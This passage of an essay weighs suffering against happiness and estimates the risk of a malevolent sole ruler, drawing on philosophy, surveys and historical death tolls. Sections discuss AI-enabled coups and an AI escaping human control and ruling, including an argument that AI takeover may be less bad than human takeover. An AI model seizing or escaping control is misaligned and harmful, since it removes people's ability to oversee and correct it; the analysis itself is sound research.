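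Crisp and Knutsson both answer by comparing agony with baldness. Losing a single hair never makes someone bald, but we still know that a person with no hair is bald. Likewise, we can know that an hour of torture is agonising and an hour with a sore hangnail isn't, without knowing where on the scale agony begins.

Even if Ord is right, his argument only proves that the weight is finite. If there are a hundred steps between a pinprick and agony, and each step doubles the badness, agony is about 10^30 times as bad as a pinprick. Someone who gave torture a weight anywhere near that would reject every ruler in the worked example that a believer in a threshold rejects.

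Crisp also compares an hour of torture followed by as many happy years as you like with the same hour split into 3,600 separate seconds, scattered across an immensely long and happy life. Choosing death over the second life looks like a mistake, which suggests that people who choose death over the first are fixating on the hour and ignoring the years. Crisp replies that we may instead be underestimating how bad the seconds are in total. He also notes that part of what makes torture so bad is fearing the next few minutes of it, which we can only grasp by imagining a continuous stretch. The second reply seems right to me about how torture is actually experienced, but it makes the threshold depend on how the pain is spread out.

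Andreas Mogensen takes a different approach. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold from two premises that many people find plausible:

1. Ten billion lives of unrelieved agony are worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives we add to a world, we make it worse overall if we also add enough lives that are only just not worth living.

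It follows from the first premise that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose it weren't, so that one tortured life was no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than 2k slightly bad ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten billion times k, which contradicts the premise. Now take any world and any number of extra good lives. By the second premise, there is some n for which:

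the world as it is > the world + good lives + n slightly bad lives

and since one tortured life is worse than n slightly bad ones:

the world + good lives + n slightly bad lives > the world + good lives + one tortured life

So no number of good lives can make up for a single tortured one. The proof also assumes that we can always rank two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. Even without the first assumption, some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, still outweighs any amount of good, and ten billion is tiny compared with estimates of how many people might live in the future.

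Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. It seems to imply that human extinction would be an improvement, since a long future will almost certainly contain at least one such life. He suggests that we could set the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. That might avoid the implication about extinction, but it does much less to defend rule by one person, because a sadist with a superintelligent AI and no one to interfere would be the most likely to push people below even that threshold.

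Someone could instead reject one of the premises, and their choice affects which rulers they should fear. If they reject the first, enough slightly miserable lives can be worse than ten billion lives of agony, so an indifferent ruler who lets vast numbers of subjects live such lives could do more harm than a torturer. If they reject the second, some lives can be so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones. In the version of this view Mogensen describes, deep goods and bads trade off against each other, and trivial ones only break ties. Mild neglect would then hardly count against a ruler who created a paradise, while torture would count heavily but not infinitely.

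In Ursula Le Guin's "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen doubts that people's reactions to stories like this show that they already believe in a threshold, as some of them think. When he imagines the child in a distant country, with the city's happiness no longer depending on her suffering, he doesn't have the same reaction. The horror seems to come from using the child. The readers who told Habryka that they would refuse a paradise containing one torture victim may also have been reacting partly to the idea of complicity.

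### When more happiness stops helping

A ceiling on the value of happiness can also create a threshold, without any sudden jump in the badness of pain. In Knutsson's example, all the happiness in the world can never be worth more than a million units, so it can make up for half a million units of suffering but not for two million.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) explains why someone might want a ceiling on value. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system. Many people find that fanatical. If there is a ceiling, it matters enormously whether we add up goods and bads separately or subtract one from the other before applying the ceiling.

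Suppose we add up goods and bads separately, treat them symmetrically, and one star system of utopia already gets us halfway to the limit on goodness. The universe we can reach has about 10^22 stars. If one part in 10^22 of a civilisation spread across all of them is bad, that amounts to a star system of misery, which is halfway to the limit on badness. The future then achieves less than half of the value it could have had, however good the rest of it is. Forethought notes that views on which bads can count for more than goods are stricter still.

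In the worked example, a large crowd is practically certain to create far more than one star system of happiness and far more than one of misery, so it reaches both limits and its future is worth 1 − w. A single ruler has a 60 percent chance of reaching the limit on happiness and a 3 percent chance of reaching the limit on suffering, so that future is worth 0.60 − 0.03w. The single ruler is better whenever w is above about 0.41. Oddly, then, a view that gives very high priority to eliminating every trace of suffering favours the single ruler, because one ruler might create none.

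But Forethought finds a limit on badness implausible, because close to such a limit, a small amount of happiness would justify any amount of further misery. Without that limit, the verdict reverses, because expected suffering is six times as high under the ruler, on a scale of 10^22 stars, while the value of any difference in happiness is still capped.

Subtracting bads from goods before applying the ceiling avoids giving extreme weight to tiny amounts of suffering, but it has a strange consequence. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled the happiness in other galaxies, the future would be no better than extinction, yet adding one utopian solar system could make it almost as good as a future can be.

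Some people don't think extra happiness has much value. Vinding describes several such views, including Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, on which a state of mind is bad only if it contains a craving for change. It implies that perfect contentment is as good as bliss, and that there is no reason to create new people in order to make them happy. Gloor calls a view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. People can hold such a view without putting a high weight on suffering, for example if they care about happiness but see little value in adding happy people, or if they weigh happiness and suffering equally but are very pessimistic about the future.

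For a tranquilist, the happiness gap in the worked example almost disappears. A kind ruler and a crowd could both make everyone alive content using a small part of one galaxy, and filling the other galaxies with joyful people would add no value. The verdict therefore depends on which arrangement causes more suffering.

A common reply to people who focus on the downside is that very good futures are much more likely than very bad ones, because our descendants will want good outcomes, whereas things would have to go wrong in quite specific ways to turn out extremely badly. This is a decent reason to expect more happiness than suffering overall, and so to want there to be a future even if w is fairly high. It is much less relevant to the choice of ruler, because a malevolent ruler would aim at suffering, so it would not have to come about by accident. Such rulers may be rare, but they account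 for all the extra suffering under one ruler in the worked example.

### What people say when asked

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied how much weight ordinary people give suffering by asking Americans recruited online to judge imaginary worlds. One experiment, with 474 participants, described a world of 1,000 people, some always extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest always extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was about 76 percent, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants imagined that everyone in the world spent part of their life in each state, and gave nearly the same answer (75 percent), so people apparently don't demand more happiness when it goes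 to someone other than the sufferer.

Torture is arguably more intense than falling in love, which could explain the result without any extra weight on suffering. So in another experiment, the researchers described mild feelings to 278 participants and said that the happy and unhappy ones were exactly equally intense, and that the people in this world would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average answer dropped to about 61 percent, or roughly 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants chose either 50 or 51, so a large minority gave suffering essentially no extra weight. Many of the rest gave it more weight than the sufferers did, which Ord considers absurd.

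The remaining experiment on this question is the most revealing about how far to trust such numbers. The researchers showed 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. They then varied whether the people in the world were mildly or extremely happy and mildly or extremely unhappy. Average answers, with the number of happy people per unhappy person in brackets, were:

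| | Mild suffering | Extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Mild happiness | 65% (1.8) | 82% (4.5) |
| Extreme happiness | 62% (1.6) | 72% (2.6) |

The answers move in the sensible direction, but far too little. If "mild" means 1 and "extreme" means 100, someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally should want 99 percent of people to be happy when mild happiness has to make up for extreme suffering, and only 1 percent when extreme happiness has to make up for mild suffering. Taken literally, the average answers of 82 and 62 percent imply a weight on suffering of about 0.05 in the first case and 160 in the second. Even if participants took "mild" to mean 10, the implied weights are about 0.5 and 16. Nobody weighs suffering so differently in the two cases. Participants were probably mostly comparing the numbers of happy and unhappy people, and adjusting a little for how happy or unhappy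 they were.

An average percentage also hides very high weights. If half the participants answered 51 percent and half answered 99 percent, the average would be 75 percent, which corresponds to a weight of 3, even though half the participants would have a weight of about 1 and the other half a weight of 99. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness is enough can only answer 100 percent, which raises the average barely more than an answer of 99 percent.

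The form of the question can matter even more than the units. In a small pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues discuss, 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused to press it. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody named a number below 800. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. The sample is tiny, but a jump from 3 to at least 800 is hard to attribute to chance. Pressing the button means hurting someone, which many people think is wrong even when the result is good. Judging whether a world is worth having doesn't involve hurting anyone.

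The asymmetry disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people a different question: how much better or worse would a world of a million neutral people become if it gained one happy person (+100) or one unhappy person (−100)? On a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint, the happy person raised the average rating by 1.06 and the unhappy person lowered it by 0.92, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A scale with only three points on either side can't register a weight of 100, so this isn't strong evidence for weighting happiness and suffering equally. It is better evidence against the idea that most people see no value in creating happy lives, a belief that is one of the main reasons for a downside-focused view.

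By comparison, differences between groups of people are modest. In the experiment about torture and falling in love, women wanted 78 percent of people to be happy and men wanted 72 percent, which imply weights of about 3.6 and 2.6. Liberals wanted a higher percentage than conservatives did, and participants' own happiness made no detectable difference.

Presumably very few of the participants had ever been tortured, which Crisp thinks is a serious problem for anyone trying to weigh torture against happiness. Even having suffered in the past may not equip someone to do this. The writer Harriet Martineau had excruciating pain from a tumour, and reported that a few hours after each attack she could imagine it no better than a healthy person could. Crisp suspects that people who have been through severe torture would be more likely to say that nothing can make up for it, and that people undergoing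 it would be more likely still, but nobody has tested this. If he is right, surveys of comfortable people understate how much weight suffering should get in the case of a sadistic ruler. A person in agony may be in no state to judge the value of happiness, but comfortable people have the same difficulty with agony.

### Which positions change sides

The survey question closest in scale to the worked example compared the best imaginable bliss with the worst imaginable suffering, and the answers implied a weight of 2.6. Answers to the question about torture and falling in love implied a weight of about 3. These survey figures have faults, but they are the most relevant ones. The 1.5 from the experiment on mild feelings is probably too low for comparing paradise with torture.

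The table shows the better arrangement at each weight, for the three chances of a malevolent ruler in the original example:

| Suffering weight | 1% chance (w* = 40) | 3% chance (w* = 8) | 10% chance (w* = 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One ruler | One ruler | One ruler |
| 1.5 | One ruler | One ruler | One ruler |
| 3 | One ruler | One ruler | Distributed |
| 10 | One ruler | Distributed | Distributed |
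| 100 | Distributed | Distributed | Distributed |
| No amount is enough | Distributed | Distributed | Distributed |

The exact risk of malevolence matters most to people with weights between 3 and 10. Someone at 3 should reject the ruler when that risk passes about 7 percent, and someone at 10 when it passes 2.5 percent. For those who weigh happiness and suffering equally, the verdict depends mostly on happiness. If distributed control produces 0.55 units of happiness instead of 0.40, they should reject a ruler with a 10 percent chance of being malevolent. Someone at a weight of 100 should reject the ruler in all three columns. But if cruel people used only a hundredth of their resources for cruelty, w* would be 800 at a 3 percent chance of malevolence, and that person would accept the ruler. Someone with a lexical view about torture would still refuse, because the ruler would still cause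 more torture in expectation.

Most people who have thought about this are unsure what the right weight is, and the average of the possible weights depends on whether happiness or suffering is assumed to have the same value on every view. Suppose you think that 1 and 100 are equally likely. If a unit of happiness is equally good on both views, it takes 1 or 100 units of happiness to make up for a unit of suffering, and the average weight is 50.5. If a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views instead, a unit of happiness makes up for 1 or 0.01 units of suffering. That averages 0.505, which gives a weight of 1/0.505, or about 2. With a break-even weight of 8, the first method favours distributed control and the second favours the single ruler.

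Forethought shows that choices like this can often decide which option looks best, and it doesn't claim to have a settled method. But it suggests that ordinary utilitarians and people who care only about suffering plausibly agree on how bad suffering is and disagree about the value of happiness. That supports the second method, which greatly limits the influence of extreme views. If you are 99 percent confident that suffering and happiness deserve equal weight, and give a 1 percent chance to the view that happiness counts for nothing, your overall weight on suffering is about 1.01 on the second method and infinite on the first.

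## How likely a malevolent or indifferent ruler is

For someone who thinks it takes between 3 and 10 units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering, the verdict in the worked example depends on whether the chance of a malevolent ruler is closer to 1 percent or to 10 percent. Both of those figures came from Herd's judgement. Surveys and history can't replace judgement entirely, but they help with three quantities whose product gives the chance:

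chance of a malevolent ruler = m × k × e

As before, m is the share of people who are malevolent, and k measures how strongly the route to sole power selects for them. The new quantity, e, is the share of malevolent people who would still want to be cruel once they were safe and had plenty of time to reflect. It doesn't measure how much suffering they would cause, which could range from tormenting one old rival to filling galaxies with victims.

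### How common cruelty is

Most of the data concern psychopathy, which combines callousness with a lack of guilt, and narcissistic personality disorder, an extreme self-importance that usually comes with little empathy. According to *What is malevolence?*, a review of research on such "dark" traits, each affects at least about 2 percent of the general population. Estimates vary with the measure and the diagnostic threshold. A meta-analysis of 16 samples, with 11,497 adults from Western countries, found a psychopathy rate of 4.5 percent, but 1.2 percent when the measure was a clinical checklist that emphasises criminal behaviour. In a survey of 43,093 Americans, the rate of narcissistic personality disorder was 6.2 percent if at least one symptom had to cause the person problems, and 1 percent if every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to.

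Many of these people are indifferent rather than malevolent in the sense that matters here. They feel nothing when others suffer, but may never go out of their way to hurt anyone. The review's figures mix indifference with cruelty because its definition of malevolence includes failing to value other people's wellbeing.

Over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries completed a questionnaire that covered cruelty more directly. Nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 percent would take a punch if somebody they disliked got two. Agreeing with such statements is far less extreme than wanting a torture chamber. Respondents may have been thinking of a violent ex-husband or a war criminal, and some may only have meant that they were very angry. Perhaps 4 percent answered insincerely, but people have more reason to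 hide such wishes than to invent them.

Far fewer people give dark answers to everything. More than two million have taken this questionnaire or a longer version at DarkFactor.org, and about 3 percent scored at least 4 out of 5, the score of someone who agrees with every callous or vengeful statement and disagrees with every kind one. The visitors weren't a random sample. They chose to test how dark their personality is, and the test may attract people who already suspect that it is dark. But they were more varied than the students psychologists usually study. One sample from the site had an average age of 30 and came from over 100 countries.

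### Who would build a hell

The most alarming evidence comes from the survey that startled Tetraspace. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes how researchers asked 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment. The researchers counted a person as both consistent and worrying only if that person gave all of these answers:

- If there is no hell, people should create one where everyone evil suffers extremely, for ever.
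- The most evil people should feel unbearable pain "forever" (other options ranged from not at all to millions of years).
- At least 1 percent of humanity deserves this.

Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents gave all three answers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

These percentages leave out almost two-thirds of the original participants. The researchers kept 1,084 people after dropping anyone who failed an attention check, gave an impossible age or didn't claim to have answered with complete honesty. They also dropped people whose answers contradicted each other, such as someone who thought that 80 percent of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60 percent deserved unbearable pain forever.

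Random clicking can't explain the results. Someone clicking at random would agree with the first statement three times in seven, choose the last of the eleven durations one time in eleven, and almost always name at least 1 percent, so only about 4 percent of random clickers would qualify. Joking or careless respondents are harder to rule out. Someone who finds it funny to demand a hell can do so consistently, and so can someone who skims the questions, notices only that they are about evil, and picks whatever looks most hostile.

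The American, British and Pakistani figures are similar partly by coincidence. On the first question alone, 51 percent of the Pakistani participants wanted to create a hell, against 18 to 20 percent of the American and British ones. Many of the Pakistani participants then gave later answers that didn't fit their first, and the share fell to 25 percent once the researchers also required "forever", and to 10.5 percent once they required all three answers. The Pakistani figure is the least trustworthy of the three because only 13 percent of the original sample had passed the filters.

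If the answers are even roughly sincere, most of the people who want a hell aren't sadists. Wanting one correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25). It correlated slightly more with some fanatical attitudes, such as thinking that society should always follow one's own core principles even if others disagree (0.37). Many of these participants presumably think of hell as justice. Few would feel called to build one themselves, since Christianity and Islam leave punishing the damned to God, and most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy. However, to create a hell, a ruler with an obedient AI might not have to do much more than answer a question, as the participants did.

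A reasonable range for m is 1 to 10 percent, with a central estimate of 3 percent. The low end is close to Herd's figure for plainly sadistic people, and the high end comes from taking the American and British answers about hell nearly at face value.

### Who ends up in sole charge

Sole rulers aren't typical people. Althaus and Baumann list many dictators with strongly malevolent traits, including Mao, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and Ceaușescu. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire, and, according to Albert Speer, he loved the film of their deaths and watched it repeatedly. But we can't infer from such a list how much more common malevolent people are among rulers than among everyone else. Some autocrats have been fairly good, and Althaus and Baumann warn that historians may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who did a lot of harm.

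Better comparisons exist for people with much less power. In the meta-analysis, the rate of psychopathy among managers, executives and a few other professional groups was 12.9 percent, almost three times the rate in the general population. *What is malevolence?* also cites a study in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of dark traits. The candidates rated themselves and had a strong incentive to understate these traits.

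Autocrats don't usually take personality tests, so researchers rely on other people's ratings. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020) compares 14 leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Putin, Erdoğan, Trump and Orbán, with 143 other candidates in elections between 2016 and 2019. On average, about six scholars rated each candidate. The autocrats scored higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), even compared with other right-wing candidates. But the scholars knew what these leaders had done and may have inferred these traits from their policies. They also didn't rate sadism, the most relevant trait here.

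Most research on politicians has similar problems. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 studies of politicians' dark traits. Four-fifths relied at least partly on outside raters, only 17.5 percent involved the politicians themselves, and most concerned Western democracies. Such studies are little help in predicting what someone would do with total power.

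Even so, a modest difference in averages can mean a large difference in how many people are extreme. Suppose dark traits follow a bell curve. The table shows what share of leaders would score as high on them as the top 1 or 3 percent of the population, depending on how many standard deviations the average leader is above the population average. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.

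| How much darker leaders are on average | As dark as the darkest 1% | As dark as the darkest 3% |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 1% | 3% |
| Half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| One standard deviation | 9.2% | 19% |

A difference of half a standard deviation gives a k of about 3, which is also roughly the ratio for managers and executives. For the same difference in averages, k is larger for rarer dispositions, so selection could matter most for the rarest and worst people.

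Seizing absolute power is a much bigger step than standing for parliament, and Tom Davidson of Forethought expects the people who do it to be unusually self-obsessed. People differ enormously in how moral they are, so selection could have a large effect. But he also argues that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on what they ultimately want. If so, the person who takes over might be a well-meaning zealot who thinks the rules don't apply to them, which would make k for cruelty lower than the record of past dictators suggests.

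AI could also change who succeeds in seizing power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects the most likely to stage a coup with AI. Any of them might get exclusive access to systems that plan, hack and design weapons better than human experts, and would then need few or no human supporters. Past plotters had to win over officers and party bosses, which took charm, deceit and a willingness to betray people. An AI-enabled takeover might reward technical foresight and an early grasp of the stakes, and it isn't obvious that people with those qualities are crueller than average.

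This is a good reason not to assume that the next dictator will resemble Stalin, but it doesn't bring k down to 1. Heads of government and generals have already risen through politics or the army, and Torges attributes most of the risk of extreme concentration to heads of government. A ruler who needs no supporters also faces one less safeguard, because officers can refuse to follow someone they think is a monster. AI may also replace those who back a leader they hope to restrain.

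*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that most fanatics who gained power did so by leading coups or revolutions, and very roughly estimates that 500 million to a billion fanatics are alive today. The three countries clearly governed by fanatical ideologies (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) together have only about 0.5 percent of world GDP and almost no chance of catching up in AI. A fanatic in Washington or in an AI company would be more dangerous. The essay suggests that fanatical and malevolent people might be only "somewhat more likely" to attempt coups than others. A range of 1 to 5 for k seems fair, with 3 in the middle.

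### What the death tolls say about rulers

The essay also sorts deaths from mass violence since 1800 by type of regime. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost all of private life, caused 60 percent of them (153 million). Other authoritarian regimes caused 30 percent (76 million), and democracies caused less than 3 percent.

These are counts, not rates per person governed. Few people lived in democracies for much of that period, so democracies had fewer opportunities to kill. If authoritarian regimes governed five times as many people for as long, for example, their rate of killing would be only twice that of democracies, even though their count is ten times as high. Totalitarian regimes would probably look even worse by rate than by count, because the deadliest lasted only a few decades and governed a minority of the world's people.

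Deaths are also a poor measure of suffering. North Korea has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, a tiny share of these totals, but nearly half of its 26 million people are malnourished and it runs a network of prison camps where torture is routine. The totals also leave out accidental famines and everything people do to animals. Not every death came from malevolence. The main cause of the killing in Leopold's Congo was greed, and that of the First World War was rivalry between states.

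Of 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, the worst ten account for 68 percent of the deaths, and fanatical ideology was a major cause of eight of those ten. This uneven distribution may be the most useful fact for estimating expected suffering. Most of the expected harm comes from a few exceptional dictators, so an ordinary dictator who steals and jails journalists is a bad guide to it.

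Some of those exceptional rulers had declared their intentions early. Hitler published *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before taking power, and Lenin was advocating a "desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. So power didn't create their fanaticism, though it may have made it worse. But this evidence comes only from people who went on to rule, and many others must have written bloodthirsty pamphlets without ever governing. *What is malevolence?* leaves open how far power itself makes people behave malevolently. If the effect is large, screening out cruel candidates would achieve less than the estimates of m and k suggest.

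### Whether the cruelty would last

A ruler who has been cruel might not stay cruel forever. Like Herd, Forethought's Davidson thinks much cruelty is a means to an end, so a secure ruler would have less reason for it. This reasoning applies well to narcissists and manipulators, who use other people for their own ends, but hardly at all to sadists, who want the suffering itself, or to people who think their victims deserve it.

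Some rulers might choose to become less malevolent if AI made it easy. In one study, even people with fairly strong dark traits rated those traits below the midpoint of a likeability scale, although they disliked them less than other people did. A small trial with detained young men found that compassion-focused therapy reduced psychopathic traits more than standard therapy did. But dictators may be an exception, because many writers attribute "malignant narcissism" to them, which by definition includes sadism that the person is comfortable with.

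Believers in deserved punishment may be even harder to change. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a hypothetical theocratic leader who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies were largely right. An AI trying to give him what he wanted might avoid telling him this. Asking what he would want if he became the person he wishes to be may not help either, because he may wish to be more devout.

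Many people who aren't theocrats also resist evidence in this way. About 30 percent of Americans say that they would stick with their religious beliefs if science contradicted them. Most of those beliefs are harmless, and many would make a ruler kinder. But this resistance means that we can't count on a very knowledgeable adviser to correct the harmful ones.

None of this gives a number for e. People answered the hell survey in minutes, while a ruler would have centuries to think. A simple first test would be to have people who want a hell discuss it at length with an AI that argues the other side, and see how many change their minds. Until someone tries this, a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for e, with 0.5 in the middle, mostly reflects ignorance.

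### How much suffering a cruel ruler would want

The worked example assumed that malevolent rulers would use everything they control to make others suffer. This is probably far too pessimistic for most of them.

Experiments suggest that sadistic people care whether their victims really suffer, so a sadistic ruler might not be satisfied with lifelike puppets that feel nothing. *What is malevolence?* also leaves open whether a powerful sadist would want suffering that they could never observe, and this matters more than almost anything else in this estimate. One person can watch only so much suffering, so a sadist who needs to watch it might cause it on one planet, while one who is pleased merely to know that it exists might cause it across a galaxy.

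How much suffering a ruler who wants to punish people would cause depends on how many they condemn. More than half of the participants in the hell survey thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter thought that at least 7 percent did. One percent of today's population is about 80 million people, and tormenting that many would take almost none of the ruler's resources if they controlled many galaxies. But if the ruler filled those galaxies with people and condemned the same share of them, the suffering would grow with the population. If condemned people used as many resources as everyone else, condemning 1 to 7 percent of people would turn 1 to 7 percent of the inhabited universe into a hell.

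A few rulers might want much more than that, because someone who believes every atom must serve the cause will never have enough. Followers can make this worse by competing to prove their loyalty, as they did during the French Revolution's Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution. Anyone who proposes a milder punishment then looks like a traitor, and the definition of an enemy keeps expanding so that there is always someone left to punish. Whether this would happen under a ruler who needed no followers is unclear.

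If one malevolent ruler in twenty used all their resources for cruelty and the rest used 1 percent, the average share would be about 6 percent, and that one ruler would account for about five-sixths of the expected suffering.

### Rulers who don't care

Indifferent rulers are almost certainly more common than malevolent ones. Two rough measures of callousness towards people are the psychopathy rate of 4.5 percent and the 12 percent of respondents to the Dark Factor questionnaire who disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. If sole rulers are between half and one standard deviation above average in dark traits, between 12 and 43 percent of them would be callous by these measures. The worked example's figure of 37 percent is towards the upper end of this range.

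Kind people often overlook other beings that can suffer. Most people who pay for factory farming would be horrified to see someone kick a dog. A ruler could likewise be generous to every human being and still neglect animals or digital minds (computer programs that can feel). If digital minds worked harder when they suffered, such a ruler might never ask whether they were suffering. But this kind of indifference is probably normal among humans, so most people who shared power would have it too, and it may add little to the suffering gap.

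*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* still gives a reason to worry mainly about malevolence. As technology improves, powerful people gain more control over what happens, so a larger share of the remaining harm should be intentional. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation, for instance, have fallen dramatically since 1800. Factory farming is a strong counterexample. Technology made it cheap to keep animals in miserable conditions, and the misery continues although hardly anyone wants it. The argument works only for suffering that people would pay to prevent if prevention were cheap enough.

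An AI that escaped human control and ruled might be indifferent to everyone. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because an AI is less likely to be sadistic or vengeful. His other main reason is that the AI models of January 2025 were already more patient, honest and selfless than people. Developers had rewarded them for being nice, while evolution often favoured selfishness in humans.

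That assessment is almost two years old, and Davidson gave reasons why later models might be less nice. He expected them to learn mostly from automated tasks with automated scoring, which would encourage drives such as using resources efficiently and doing only what the task requires. A ruler with those drives could waste most of the universe without wishing anyone harm, and would have no particular reason to notice if its projects caused suffering. A takeover would also show that some of the AI's training had failed. Niceness in conversation is weak evidence about a system in that position, and the premise would need new tests on current models before anyone relied on it.

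AI systems could also turn out malevolent by mistake. For example, a sign error during training might reward a system for the behaviour its developers wanted to prevent. The chance seems small, but it doesn't depend on anyone being cruel, so the surveys of human personality don't help estimate it.

### A range for the chance of malevolence

Putting the three quantities together for human rulers gives:

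| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would be cruel (m) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Selection into sole power (k) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Share whose cruelty would last (e) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a malevolent ruler | 0.2% | 4.5% | 40% |

This range is too wide, because all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either end. If the errors are independent, combining them by adding the squares of their logarithms narrows the range to about 0.7 to 18 percent. The top should come down a little further, since a disposition that is already common leaves less room for selection. If a tenth of all people were cruel, for example, a k of 5 would make half of all rulers cruel. A range of 1 to 15 percent is defensible and similar to Herd's, although he was estimating the chance of a truly horrible ruler, and many of the rulers counted here would have only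 a limited number of victims.

That difference affects the break-even weight more than anything else. Take the middle estimates, keep the worked example's happiness gap of 0.20, and continue to assume that sharing power would prevent half of all intended cruelty. After reflection, 1.5 percent of people in general are still cruel (3 percent times 0.5), and with a k of 3 the suffering gap is 0.015 × 2.5 = 0.0375, multiplied by the average share of resources that cruel people use for cruelty:

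| Average share used for cruelty | Suffering gap | w* |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0375 | 5.3 |
| 6% | 0.00225 | 89 |
| 1% | 0.000375 | 533 |

At the top of the table, someone with a suffering weight of 10 should reject the single ruler. At 6 percent, the same person should accept the ruler by a wide margin, provided that neglect causes about the same amount of suffering under both arrangements. The share used for cruelty is therefore the weakest part of the estimate. It could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 percent to more than 10 percent, and the closest thing to a measurement is the percentage of humanity that participants in an online survey said they would condemn.

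## Whether sharing control prevents suffering or adds to it

When a thousand people share power, the others may stop one who is cruel. But they may also threaten and fight each other, whereas a ruler without rivals has nobody to fight. The larger effect determines which arrangement causes more suffering, and so whether extra weight on suffering counts against a single ruler or in favour of one.

### Forbidding cruelty, or paying people to stop

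Few people support torture, and a great many mildly oppose it. If 1 percent of voters want to torture people and 99 percent would rather they didn't, the 99 percent can forbid it even if they don't feel strongly, and doing so costs them little beyond paying the police. Even in the hell survey, only a minority in each country consistently wanted a hell.

Voting does less for animals and digital minds, because most people overlook their suffering. But the few who care could compensate the rest for changing their ways. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a company that trains its robots with a very effective algorithm that makes them suffer. People who want to prevent suffering could offer the company stars and planets in exchange for using a slightly costlier algorithm that doesn't.

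Suppose switching to the painless algorithm reduces every owner's output by 1 percent. A group with 1 percent of all resources could then compensate the owners of the other 99 percent and still have a little left over. This would use up nearly everything the group had, but people who mainly want to prevent suffering have little other use for their resources. If a single ruler who was indifferent to suffering controlled everything, the same group would have nothing to offer the ruler in return for switching.

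In the worked example, indifferent rulers added 0.0185 units of suffering. If distributed control would otherwise add the same amount, and payments like these halved it, the suffering gap would rise from 0.025 to about 0.034 and w* would fall from 8 to about 5.8.

### Tomasik's bargain

Tomasik argues more broadly that people who want to reduce suffering should prefer compromise to a winner-takes-all contest. In his example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to remove most of that suffering even if it means eliminating most habitats. The two sides are racing to build the AI that will control the future, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If each side scores total victory as 100 and defeat as 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

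The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60 percent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulations that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side would score this deal at about 60, so both should prefer it to the race.

The deal also reduces suffering. If the ecosystems contain 100 units of it, the race leaves 50 on average, while the deal leaves 40, assuming the animals removed account for 60 percent of the suffering.

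Weaker parties can gain too. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. Tomasik assumes that when the welfarists score A, the most the ecologists can score is:

100 − A²/100

He then applies a standard solution from bargaining theory, which picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. The welfarists score about 34 and the ecologists about 88. If the welfarists' score is the percentage of suffering they prevent, expected suffering falls from 80 to 66.

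A contest for sole control fairly represents concentrated control as long as nobody knows who will win. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering and knew that the welfarists would win should reject the bargain, because a total welfarist victory would leave no suffering. The bargain also gives each side influence in proportion to its power, so a powerful group that wanted suffering would get some of it.

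### When deals fail

People still go to war, partly because they are overconfident. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning. The welfarists won't accept a deal worth less than 70 to them, but on Tomasik's curve that leaves at most 51 for the ecologists, who also want at least 70. With this curve, a deal is possible only if neither side puts its own chances above about 62 percent, or if one side's estimate is low enough to offset the other's higher one.

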